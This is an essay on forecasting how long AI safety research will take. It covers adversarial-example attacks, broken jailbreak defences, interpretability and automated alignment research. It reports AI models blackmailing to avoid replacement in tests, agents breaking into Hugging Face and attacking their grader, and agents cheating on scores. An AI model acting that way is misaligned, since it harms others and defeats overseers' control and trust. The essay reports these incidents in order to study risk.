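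## Estimates of how hard it is to make AI safe

If an AI company can replace its human researchers with AI in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, the danger will depend partly on how much safety research people have finished by then. A safety timeline compares the time this research needs with the time left before AI systems become dangerous. Forecasters have used surveys, tournaments and detailed models to estimate the time left. Estimates of the time needed are much rarer, and most don't give a date.

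Much AI safety research is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers also work on robustness, so that nobody can trick a system into misbehaving, and on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

### No agreed finish line

Alignment has no test like the ones for chess, where anyone could see that Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and translation, which anyone who reads both languages can judge. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* proposes that people will have solved it when they have built superintelligent AI agents, avoided being overthrown by them, and gained access to a significant share of the benefits from some of them. The definition is sensible, but nobody can check whether people have met it until superintelligence exists, when a mistake could be fatal.

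Researchers therefore score substitutes, such as how often a model lies in a test. A model may pass because it recognizes the test. The standard also rises as models improve, because a dishonest agent with access to a company's network can do more harm than a dishonest chatbot. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes alignment as improving with capability, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that companies must make AI "millions of times safer" to reach the standards expected of nuclear reactors, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. A millionfold improvement requires six tenfold improvements, and in driverless cars each tenfold improvement took about as much work as the one before.

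*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, is one of the few attempts to estimate the total work needed to make AI safe, in person-years. Its author thinks the task is harder than developing steam engines was but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done. If so, four to nine times as much work remains as researchers have already done. The guess assumes that the remaining work resembles the finished part, and Bar-Hillel's 80% fallacy is a reason to doubt that.

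AI Impacts put the question to a much larger group in its 2023 survey of AI researchers, and 57% thought alignment was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on. Their answers compare alignment's difficulty with that of other problems but don't estimate when it will be solved, and the same respondents had put mathematics and household wiring in the wrong order.

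### Adversarial examples

Robustness has the longest record of measured results. In December 2013, Christian Szegedy of Google and his colleagues reported that they could make an image-recognition network misidentify a photograph by making changes too small for people to see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published a simple way to make them:

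x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

Here *x* is the original picture and *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is. For each pixel, sign(∇L) is +1 if brightening that pixel would make the answer worse and −1 if darkening it would. The attacker changes every pixel by the same tiny amount, ε, in whichever direction makes the answer worse. In the best-known example, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence, and after the change it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

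The attack works because small changes add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by +1 or −1 and adds the results. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the total by 100.

Researchers soon announced defences, which others broke. In 2015 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues reported that their method, defensive distillation, had cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. Within a year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks that beat it every time. In 2018 they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making it hard to calculate which changes to an input would fool the network. The three researchers found other ways to calculate those changes and defeated six of these defences completely and one partly.

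The inventors had mostly tested their defences against existing attacks, although a real attacker would study the defence first. Similarly, the 1954 translation program had looked good because its designers chose the sentences it translated.

Robustness also allows a rare direct comparison between forecasts of safety and of ability. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of several AI scores for June 2022. They included the score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and the best classifier's accuracy on small pictures that an attacker had altered within a fixed limit.

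| Score in June 2022 | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 13% | 50% |
| Correct answers on attacked pictures | 70% | 67% |

Researchers first passed the predicted robustness score early in 2023, about 18 months after the forecast. The forecasters had expected it to take 10 months, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was about 1.8. They hadn't expected a score of 50% on MATH until 2025, and the ratio there was about 0.2. The error on robustness was small and the measure was narrow, but the same forecasters, in the same summer, underestimated the difficulty of a safety problem and greatly overestimated the difficulty of mathematics.

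By 2024 the best classifier, built by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, correctly identified 74% of the attacked pictures and 94% of unaltered ones. They trained it on pictures altered by attacks, the defence that has lasted best. They extrapolated from their results and estimated that more computation would raise accuracy on attacked pictures only slowly, to a limit of about 90%.

Language models are similarly vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. In October 2025, Carlini and other researchers tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

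Defences against misuse now take longer to break. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of dangerous biology questions in one model, and over seven hours in another released six months later. They still found such jailbreaks in every system they tested. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

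### Two research programmes that ended early

In 2017 MIRI, the non-profit that had collected the old AI forecasts, tried to avoid these weaknesses by starting a programme to design new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than neural networks. It kept most of the results private. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that its leaders, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

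MIRI admitted failure more plainly than most research organizations do when no deadline forces them to. But it had never given a date that could be checked, and because outsiders hadn't seen the work, they couldn't learn which ideas had failed or why.

MIRI then lowered its estimate of the whole field's chances. In January 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives its researchers' view that smarter-than-human AI would cause "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone developed it this decade. Like Bar-Hillel after his tour of translation laboratories, MIRI's leaders moved from doubting particular methods to doubting that anyone would succeed. Their claim is more limited than his, since they say the work will come too late, not that it is impossible.

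OpenAI made the clearest dated estimate in July 2023, when it announced a team that would solve the "core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence in four years. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped win the 2012 ImageNet competition, led the team with Jan Leike. According to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

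The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. The deadline of July 2027 hasn't passed, so no ratio can be calculated for the technical estimate yet. Nobody will learn whether the team could have met the deadline, because the plan also depended on OpenAI's continued support, which ended first. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he kept working on building an AI that could do alignment research.

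### Narrower aims for interpretability

Interpretability researchers can see every number inside a neural network but not what the numbers mean. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one may respond to several unrelated things, such as Korean text and legal citations.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate these meanings. Suppose a model represents a word with 4,000 numbers. The autoencoder converts them into a list of perhaps 60,000 features, nearly all of them zero for any one word, and then rebuilds the original 4,000 numbers from the list. Training penalizes it for errors in the rebuilt numbers and for using too many features at once. If the training works, many features correspond to something a person can name. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, and when researchers strengthened it, Claude brought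 the bridge into nearly every conversation.

After early success with this method in October 2023, Anthropic said that the next main obstacle to interpreting language models was "engineering rather than science". In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, it thought the missing insight had been found and mostly grind remained.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the features were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests. It compared them with a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds the results. The probe did better, especially on kinds of requests that hadn't appeared in training. In March 2025 the team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The result was evidence against the idea that only engineering work remained, but it doesn't show that the features are meaningless. They may still help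 researchers discover problems that nobody has thought to train a probe for.

A month later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set a goal that by 2027 interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems". In the same essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he bet strongly that within five to ten years it would work like a medical scan even on very advanced models. He also thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, interpretability could reach that point three to nine years after the systems for which it was most needed.

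The 2027 goal will be hard to score, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Anthropic tried one solution in 2025 by training a hidden aim into a model and asking four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data. This method gives a clear score, but faults that people plant may be easier to find than those that training produces by accident.

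Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had joined the field hoping to work out in detail how networks reach their answers. In May 2025 he argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, and that developers should treat it as one safeguard among several. In December 2025 he and his team set out a "pragmatic" approach in which researchers start from a specific safety problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try simple methods first. The approach resembles the shared tests that DARPA introduced to speech recognition research in the 1980s. Nanda's team could now notice sooner when a method failed, but it had given up its original goal.

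In 2023, before these revisions, AI Impacts asked AI researchers whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. Only 20% of respondents thought this more likely than not.

### Researchers who lowered their estimates

Leike has become more optimistic. In early 2025, models trained heavily by reward were lying and cheating on tests, which made him nervous enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he admits that the memo "didn't age well".

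His main evidence is automated auditing. One AI system puts the model under test in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A second AI system judges the model's behavior. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. In one kind of test, models working on their own had often used blackmail to avoid being replaced. After Anthropic added some training examples aimed at the problem, the blackmail rate fell to about zero and stayed there.

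Leike considered whether the models were behaving well only because they knew they were being tested. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made one model, Claude Opus 4.5, suspicious of tests. Afterwards the model was less aware of being tested and behaved better, whereas it would have behaved worse if its good behaviour had been faked. This is good evidence about one model, although Leike calls the auditing method "very imperfect".

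Other researchers made larger revisions. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme for the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Transformer also reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough.

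Researchers who lowered their estimates had two main reasons. The first is that language models learn from human writing and pick up a good understanding of human values before any safety training. In the 2010s, many researchers had expected advanced AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo Zero had, and nobody knew how to teach such a system human values. A reader replying to *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* pointed out that pessimists had wrongly expected intelligent machines to pursue their goals ruthlessly. The second reason is that models have improved in small steps, so researchers can learn from their mistakes, whereas many in the 2010s thought the first attempt would have to succeed.

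Earlier pessimistic predictions failed on both points, so researchers were right to revise their estimates. But a model can understand what people value without acting on it, and learning from mistakes works only while people can notice them. Leike says researchers are still working in "easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. He calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem and admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks with no clear right answer, even though it focused on them.

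Events in 2026 also weakened the case for optimism. In July, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to, and tried to break into the system that graded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents don't disprove the improvement Leike measured, which was in earlier models. But his audits tested models individually, and the July incident involved hundreds of agents working together.

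Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50% and called for a pause. He doesn't claim the number is precise, but uses it to express how many basic questions about AI safety remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course.

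Irving and Leike disagree about whether researchers will be able to keep correcting their mistakes. One hopeful argument is that models won't learn to seize power because developers train them on tasks of about a week, which is too short for seizing power to be useful. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A model that can correct its own errors could pursue a goal for years by doing one week's work after another. Cotra had earlier asked a related question about whether people could divide long projects into short tasks.

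Irving's estimate is six to ten times as high as Dalrymple's, and both men know the research well. A single outcome can't show which of them was better calibrated, and if the worst happened, nobody would be left to check. The two men may also be assuming different amounts of effort to make AI safe. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to control untrustworthy AI, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international cooperation and large investments could bring it down to 7%.

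### Can AI do the safety research?

Since 2023, Leike's plan has been for people to build an AI researcher about as good as they are, check that it is trustworthy, and have it work out how to align superintelligence instead of doing so themselves. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith explains that this is appealing because the work may be enormous and urgent, and human researchers are slow and few. If AI could do the work, estimates based on how long it would take people might be far too long.

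AI already does well when it can measure its progress. For example, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents did better than human researchers on a problem OpenAI's team had set in 2023. In this problem, a weaker model has to supervise the training of a stronger one, as people would have to supervise superintelligence. Progress is measured by how much of the gap between the two models is recovered. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong one would get 90% after learning from correct answers, then a strong model that gets 75% after learning from the weak model's answers has recovered half the gap.

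*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the idea to ten failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small open model and sharing their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and methods that damaged the model's general ability didn't count.

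Each method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. If a model is honest in 40% of cases and retraining raises this to 91%, the method has closed 85% of the gap (51 of 60 percentage points). The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on several tests, which is zero if any one score is zero, so a method couldn't win by doing well on only some of the tests.

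In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods that Claude agents found reduced all ten alignment failures. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Claude's method closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

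The comparison favours the AI because the human researchers couldn't see how well their ideas worked and improve them, while Claude's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest a division of work in which people decide how to measure a failure, AI searches for fixes, and people then refine those fixes. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

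AI did much worse on tasks with no measurable result. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The paper's estimate for another human researcher was 77%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

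With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. The human results may be more troubling, because researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77% only after these discussions, and by keeping only the judgements the researchers felt sure of and the pairs with clearly different scores. If experts can't agree on which project would help, it is hard to train a model to choose well, or to estimate how much useful work is left.

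Leike thinks AI can partly make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the promising experiments. He adds that his team spends only a small part of its time on such judgements. But someone still has to recognize the promising results, and the time a decision takes is a poor measure of its importance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes three case studies in which AI agents did alignment research. Each run produced a couple of hundred pull requests (proposed changes to a project's files) full of dense jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated to raise their scores, and often improved the score without addressing the question it stood for.

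*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which AI systems doing safety research, with no intent to deceive, produce a convincing but wrong argument that a dangerous system is safe. The danger comes from errors that many pieces of research share. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it only once in ten billion cases. Ten copies of the same model might all miss it nearly 10% of the time, because they learned from the same data and share the same blind spots. The paper acknowledges that human researchers share biases too, so AI systems should be compared with real research groups, not with ten independent reviewers.

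### A delay of six weeks

Another way to improve a safety timeline is to slow AI development. Amodei thought this made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In September 2026 he argued that models had become good research subjects and that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He believed "even an extra year or two" of alignment work before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

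Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had caused the delay, and called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

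The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The figure is also rough because the same model's forecast of how fast AI would speed up research by November was badly wrong. But even if the true delay were five times as long, it would be about two weeks.

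The estimate doesn't measure what Amodei set out to achieve. Six weeks may be enough to fix known weaknesses in one model's security or training, whether or not it postpones dangerous AI. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic lost by the decision. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company would have spent those weeks finishing other models anyway.

Lifland also disagrees about how much time safety needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and he doesn't believe researchers are "just a year or two away" from knowing how to align superintelligence. Neither he nor Amodei gives a calculation in these essays that others could check, the way they can check the doubling times in a forecast of AI's abilities.

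Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The delays add up because the wait applies to each new model, but researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, about a third of the shorter delay Amodei hopes for.

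## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and what follows for safety planning

A delay of 126 days would help if safety research were a few months late, but hardly at all if it were ten years late. Planners therefore need to know how wrong estimates of difficulty usually are, and in which direction. The table lists prominent forecasts from each case, with a lesson that researchers drew then or later. The last three columns show how each lesson did on the tests of durability: whether it carried over to new tasks, outlasted the people who learned it, and improved estimates in both directions. "At least" marks a ratio that is a lower bound because nobody has finished the task.

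| Forecast | Actual ÷ predicted time | Stated lesson | New tasks | Outlasted people | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960: machines can do all human work in 20 years | At least 3.3 | General intelligence is far off, so avoid giving dates | No | Partly | No |
| Dostert, 1954: useful translation in 5 years | 12.4 | An early success may cover only the easy part | Yes | Yes | No |
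| Papert, 1966: naming tools and cups in 8 weeks | About 300 | Perception is harder than reasoning (Moravec's paradox) | Partly | Yes | No |
| Lenat, 1986: everyday knowledge in 350 person-years | At least 5.7 (effort, not time) | Score every program on the same unseen problems | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Simon, 1957: a computer chess champion in 10 years | 4.0 | A champion program needn't think like a person | No | Yes | No |
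| Coulom, 2014: a program beats a top Go player in 10 years | 0.18 | General methods that use more computation win in the end (the bitter lesson) | Yes | Too early | Partly |
| Hinton, 2016: AI outperforms radiologists in 5 years | 0.6 on narrow tests, at least 2.0 for the whole job | Forecast tasks, not professions | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| Krafcik, 2018: up to a million driverless trips a day by 2020 | At least 3 | A demonstration is far from dependable use | Yes | Too early | Partly |
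| AI researchers, 2024: a Millennium Prize problem in 29 years | 0.06 | Convert scores to log-odds and trust the newest trend | Too early | Too early | Partly |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: automated AI research in 2027 | About 1.3 so far | Publish the model and grade it | Too early | Too early | Partly |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: 70% on attacked pictures in 10 months | 1.8 | Test a defence against attackers who have studied it | No | Too early | Too early |

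No lesson passes all three tests. Shared scoring comes closest, but it helps only with tasks that are easy to score. Some of the other verdicts are debatable. The lesson from chess fails the first test because the same experts who accepted it later assumed that Go did require human-like thought. The lesson about attackers fails because developers of jailbreak defences later repeated the mistake that developers of image defences had made.

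Eight of these eleven forecasts set the date too soon, two set it too late, and Hinton's did both. The table over-represents forecasts that became famous, so it doesn't show that forecasters are usually too optimistic. Hut's forecast of a hundred years for Go (a ratio of 0.19 or less), Brooks's forecast of 2032 for San Francisco (0.46 or less) and the 2021 forecast for school competition mathematics (0.2) all set the date too late.

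### Mitchell's four fallacies

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave the best-known explanation of the optimistic errors in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The paper describes four fallacies that she thought experts still committed even though they knew about them.

One fallacy described in Melanie Mitchell's "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" is to place narrow intelligence on a continuum with general intelligence, so that every impressive program looks like a step towards human-level AI. This is the same as Bar-Hillel's fallacy of the first step. Her examples were the chess machine Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3. The warning was right about Deep Blue, which led to nothing outside chess. It was much less useful for GPT-3, because developers extended the same approach to produce models that translate, write programs and prove theorems.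 Knowing about the fallacy doesn't help a forecaster tell which narrow successes will lead further.

Another fallacy is to assume that tasks are as easy or hard for machines as they are for people. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading neural network researcher, wrote that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Mitchell objected that much of what the brain does in that second is unconscious and very complex. The trouble robots have screwing in a light bulb supports her objection. But in 2021 she also listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

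Her third fallacy is the wishful mnemonic, Drew McDermott's term for naming a piece of code after what its author hopes it does. She applied the term to benchmarks. By 2021 programs had outscored people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", and news outlets had reported that computers read better than humans. But some programs had only learned which words tend to go with the right answer. Her warning has held up well. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, in which researchers hid one of the answer options and GPT-4 guessed it correctly 57% of the time, so it may have seen the questions in training. The warning matters less when people can judge the result directly, as they can with a proof, because the program's name doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

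Of the fallacies Mitchell described, her argument against the idea that intelligence is all in the brain has held up worst. She cited research suggesting that human thought depends on the body, and criticized Hinton for implying that networks mainly needed more connections to understand documents as people do. Language models without bodies have since become far more capable, partly by growing larger. In the interview *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she said she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence needs a body, though she thought having one makes learning more efficient.

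At a workshop in 2021, Mitchell added a fifth fallacy, the belief that intelligence can exist in a pure form, separate from an agent's goals, biases and limits (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*). She had used the same argument against the fear that a superintelligent machine might pursue an absurd goal, such as turning the Earth into paperclips, because she doubted that it could be so clever without common sense. Language models did pick up a good deal of common sense from human writing, but OpenAI's agents still broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

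Most of these fallacies can explain only why forecasters were too optimistic. The one about easy and hard things can also lead people to predict that AI will prove a great theorem later than it does, as AI researchers did in the surveys of 2023 and 2024. Mitchell also expected the cycle of AI booms and winters to continue, but no winter had come by late 2026. More recently, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she has argued that researchers lack adequate ways to measure what machines can do and should adapt the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals. Poor measurement is a better diagnosis than "harder than we think" because it can mislead both optimists and pessimists.

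### Judging the method instead of the task

A simpler explanation is that forecasters judged the method they had while believing they were judging the task. Dostert and Bar-Hillel looked at the same kind of translation program. Dostert extrapolated from its early success and Bar-Hillel from its later failure, and both were wrong because a different method eventually succeeded.

Speech recognition followed the same course. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so every year for decades. It took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. Repeating the same forecast can be reasonable, since a breakthrough can be equally likely every year. But if "a few years" meant an even chance within three, the chance of still waiting after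 thirty years would be (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, which makes bad luck a poor explanation.

Moravec made the same mistake about the method but may have come closer on the date. In Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he says he expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people would program, and didn't foresee networks that develop their abilities from data. He based his forecast of human-level machines by 2028 on a hundred-year record of how much computation a dollar could buy, beginning with clerks and mechanical calculators. That trend didn't depend on how anyone would write the software.

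*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a general reason to forecast this way. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but progress over long periods has been regular in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy. A forecaster can therefore extend a trend that has already continued through several changes of method. But it is hard to know what level the trend must reach. Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI, for example, differed by a factor of 10¹⁷.

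This explanation fits more of the cases in the table than any of Mitchell's fallacies does, but not all of them. Simon already had the basic method for chess in 1957 but misjudged how much computation it would need. In December 2024 language models were already good at competition mathematics, so the researchers who put a Millennium Prize problem three decades away had seen the right kind of system but misjudged how fast it would improve.

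Asking more people may not make forecasts more accurate. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even when the individual forecasters aren't. That works if their errors are independent and cancel out. Thousands of researchers who have all learned from the same recent systems are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

### Money, reputation and short memories

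Forecasters may also say what their funders want to hear. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the field's name was a marketing term from the start, which McCarthy's group chose partly to appeal to the foundation they hoped would pay for the Dartmouth workshop. Incentives plausibly explain why executives promised driverless cars so confidently. By the same reasoning, the heads of AI companies should have the worst recent record, but Todd found them only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, were among those who underestimated progress most.

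Academic estimates don't closely track funding either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists 19 surveys about human-level or high-level machine intelligence, the earliest from 1972. Most of the combined forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but in the surveys since 2016 most fell between 2040 and 2070, so researchers were giving later dates during a boom. Incentives seem to affect who makes public forecasts, and how boldly, more than what researchers privately expect.

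Money can also change the outcome. Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips were steadily improving became the industry's timetable, and in a passage that Sarma and colleagues quote, he called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies invested to keep up with the timetable because they expected their rivals to. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. After the ALPAC report, many people concluded that machine translation was hopeless, and the lack of American funding helped keep its quality poor. The ratios in the table therefore depend partly on how hard a task was and partly on how many people tried it.

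Turnover among forecasters is the weakest of these explanations. If forecasts failed mainly because newcomers hadn't learned the old lessons, people who had lived through a failure should have done better the next time. But Drew McDermott warned of an AI winter in 1984 and then misjudged Deep Blue in 1996. Cotra has underestimated AI more than once. Pieraccini and his colleagues repeated their own forecast.

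Errors sometimes persist after a written correction, though. Sarma and colleagues still quote the finding that experts' AI forecasts look like those of non-experts, ten years after Sotala explained that he and Armstrong had based it on a misread column.

### Which tasks arrive early

Knowing even just the direction of a forecast's likely error would help planners. Three features of a task might predict that direction: whether a computer can check the answers, whether plenty of data is available to learn from, and whether rare failures have serious consequences. The table applies these features to eight forecasts.

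| Task and year of forecast | Predicted date | Easy to check | Plentiful data | Rare failures costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 1954 | Too soon | No | No | No |
| Chess champion, 1957 | Too soon | Yes | No | No |
| Go, 2014 | Too late | Yes | Yes | No |
| Radiologist's whole job, 2016 | Too soon | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless taxis, 2018 | Too soon | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recognizing attacked pictures, 2021 | Too soon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
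| Millennium Prize problem, 2024 | Too late | Yes | Yes | No |
| Household challenges for robots, 2025 | Too late | Partly | No | No |

Automatic checking helps because a program can make millions of attempts and learn from the results without waiting for a person. Go and mathematics fit this explanation, but chess and image classifiers under attack don't. In 1957 anyone could check who had won a chess game, but no program could learn much from the result, and computers were far too slow. A computer can instantly score a classifier on images altered to fool it, yet progress was still slower than forecast.

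In these cases, the amount of data available was a poor guide to a task's difficulty. Waymo and the hospitals had enormous amounts of data, but little of it covered the unusual situations in which their systems failed. Robots passed Holson's household tests within months, although data on handling objects is scarce.

Of the three features, tolerance for rare failures best separates the forecasts that were too early from those that were too late, and it sorts all six made since 2014 correctly. A system that fails 999 times out of 1,000 can still succeed in mathematics, where one correct proof is enough, but a taxi company can't tolerate one crash in 1,000 rides. With eight forecasts, three features and known outcomes, though, it is easy to find a rule that seems to work. Brooks is also an exception, because he predicted that a driverless service in a major city would arrive later than it did.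 He started from how slowly past technologies spread, while Krafcik started from a car that already worked. Forecasts about the same task can therefore be too early or too late, depending on what the forecaster starts from.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who are known for doubting predictions of sudden transformation, now make a similar distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose results are easy to verify. When the three researchers had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

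Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time at work with the length estimated from their benchmark scores. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The size of this gap is uncertain because the tasks differ and real work is messier than a test. Even a gap a third as large would substantially change forecasts that extend the benchmark curve.

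Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, patients still have to wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as fixed, and they want researchers to work out which trials could safely be shorter. In a separate note on automation at Anthropic, Narayanan cites software as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off.

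Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says this way of thinking about AI's effects is correct unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before shows why this exception matters, though it doesn't show that such a discontinuity has occurred.

The argument about institutions seems right for medicine and employment. It is less reassuring about dangerous abilities, because a criminal can use a capable model without waiting for a hospital or regulator to adopt it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't have to wait for an institution either. Kapoor and colleagues answer this partly by calling for resilience, meaning defences that limit the harm when a model misbehaves or somebody misuses it. They consider resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks,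 and see alignment as only one of many defences.

### How opposite errors combine

Safety research is more like developing driverless taxis than mastering Go, because nobody can fully check whether a very capable model is aligned, and one rare failure might be disastrous. Many dangerous abilities are easier to check. For example, an attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails. If the pattern since 2014 continues, forecasters will underestimate how long it takes to make models adequately safe and overestimate how long it takes for dangerous capabilities to arrive.

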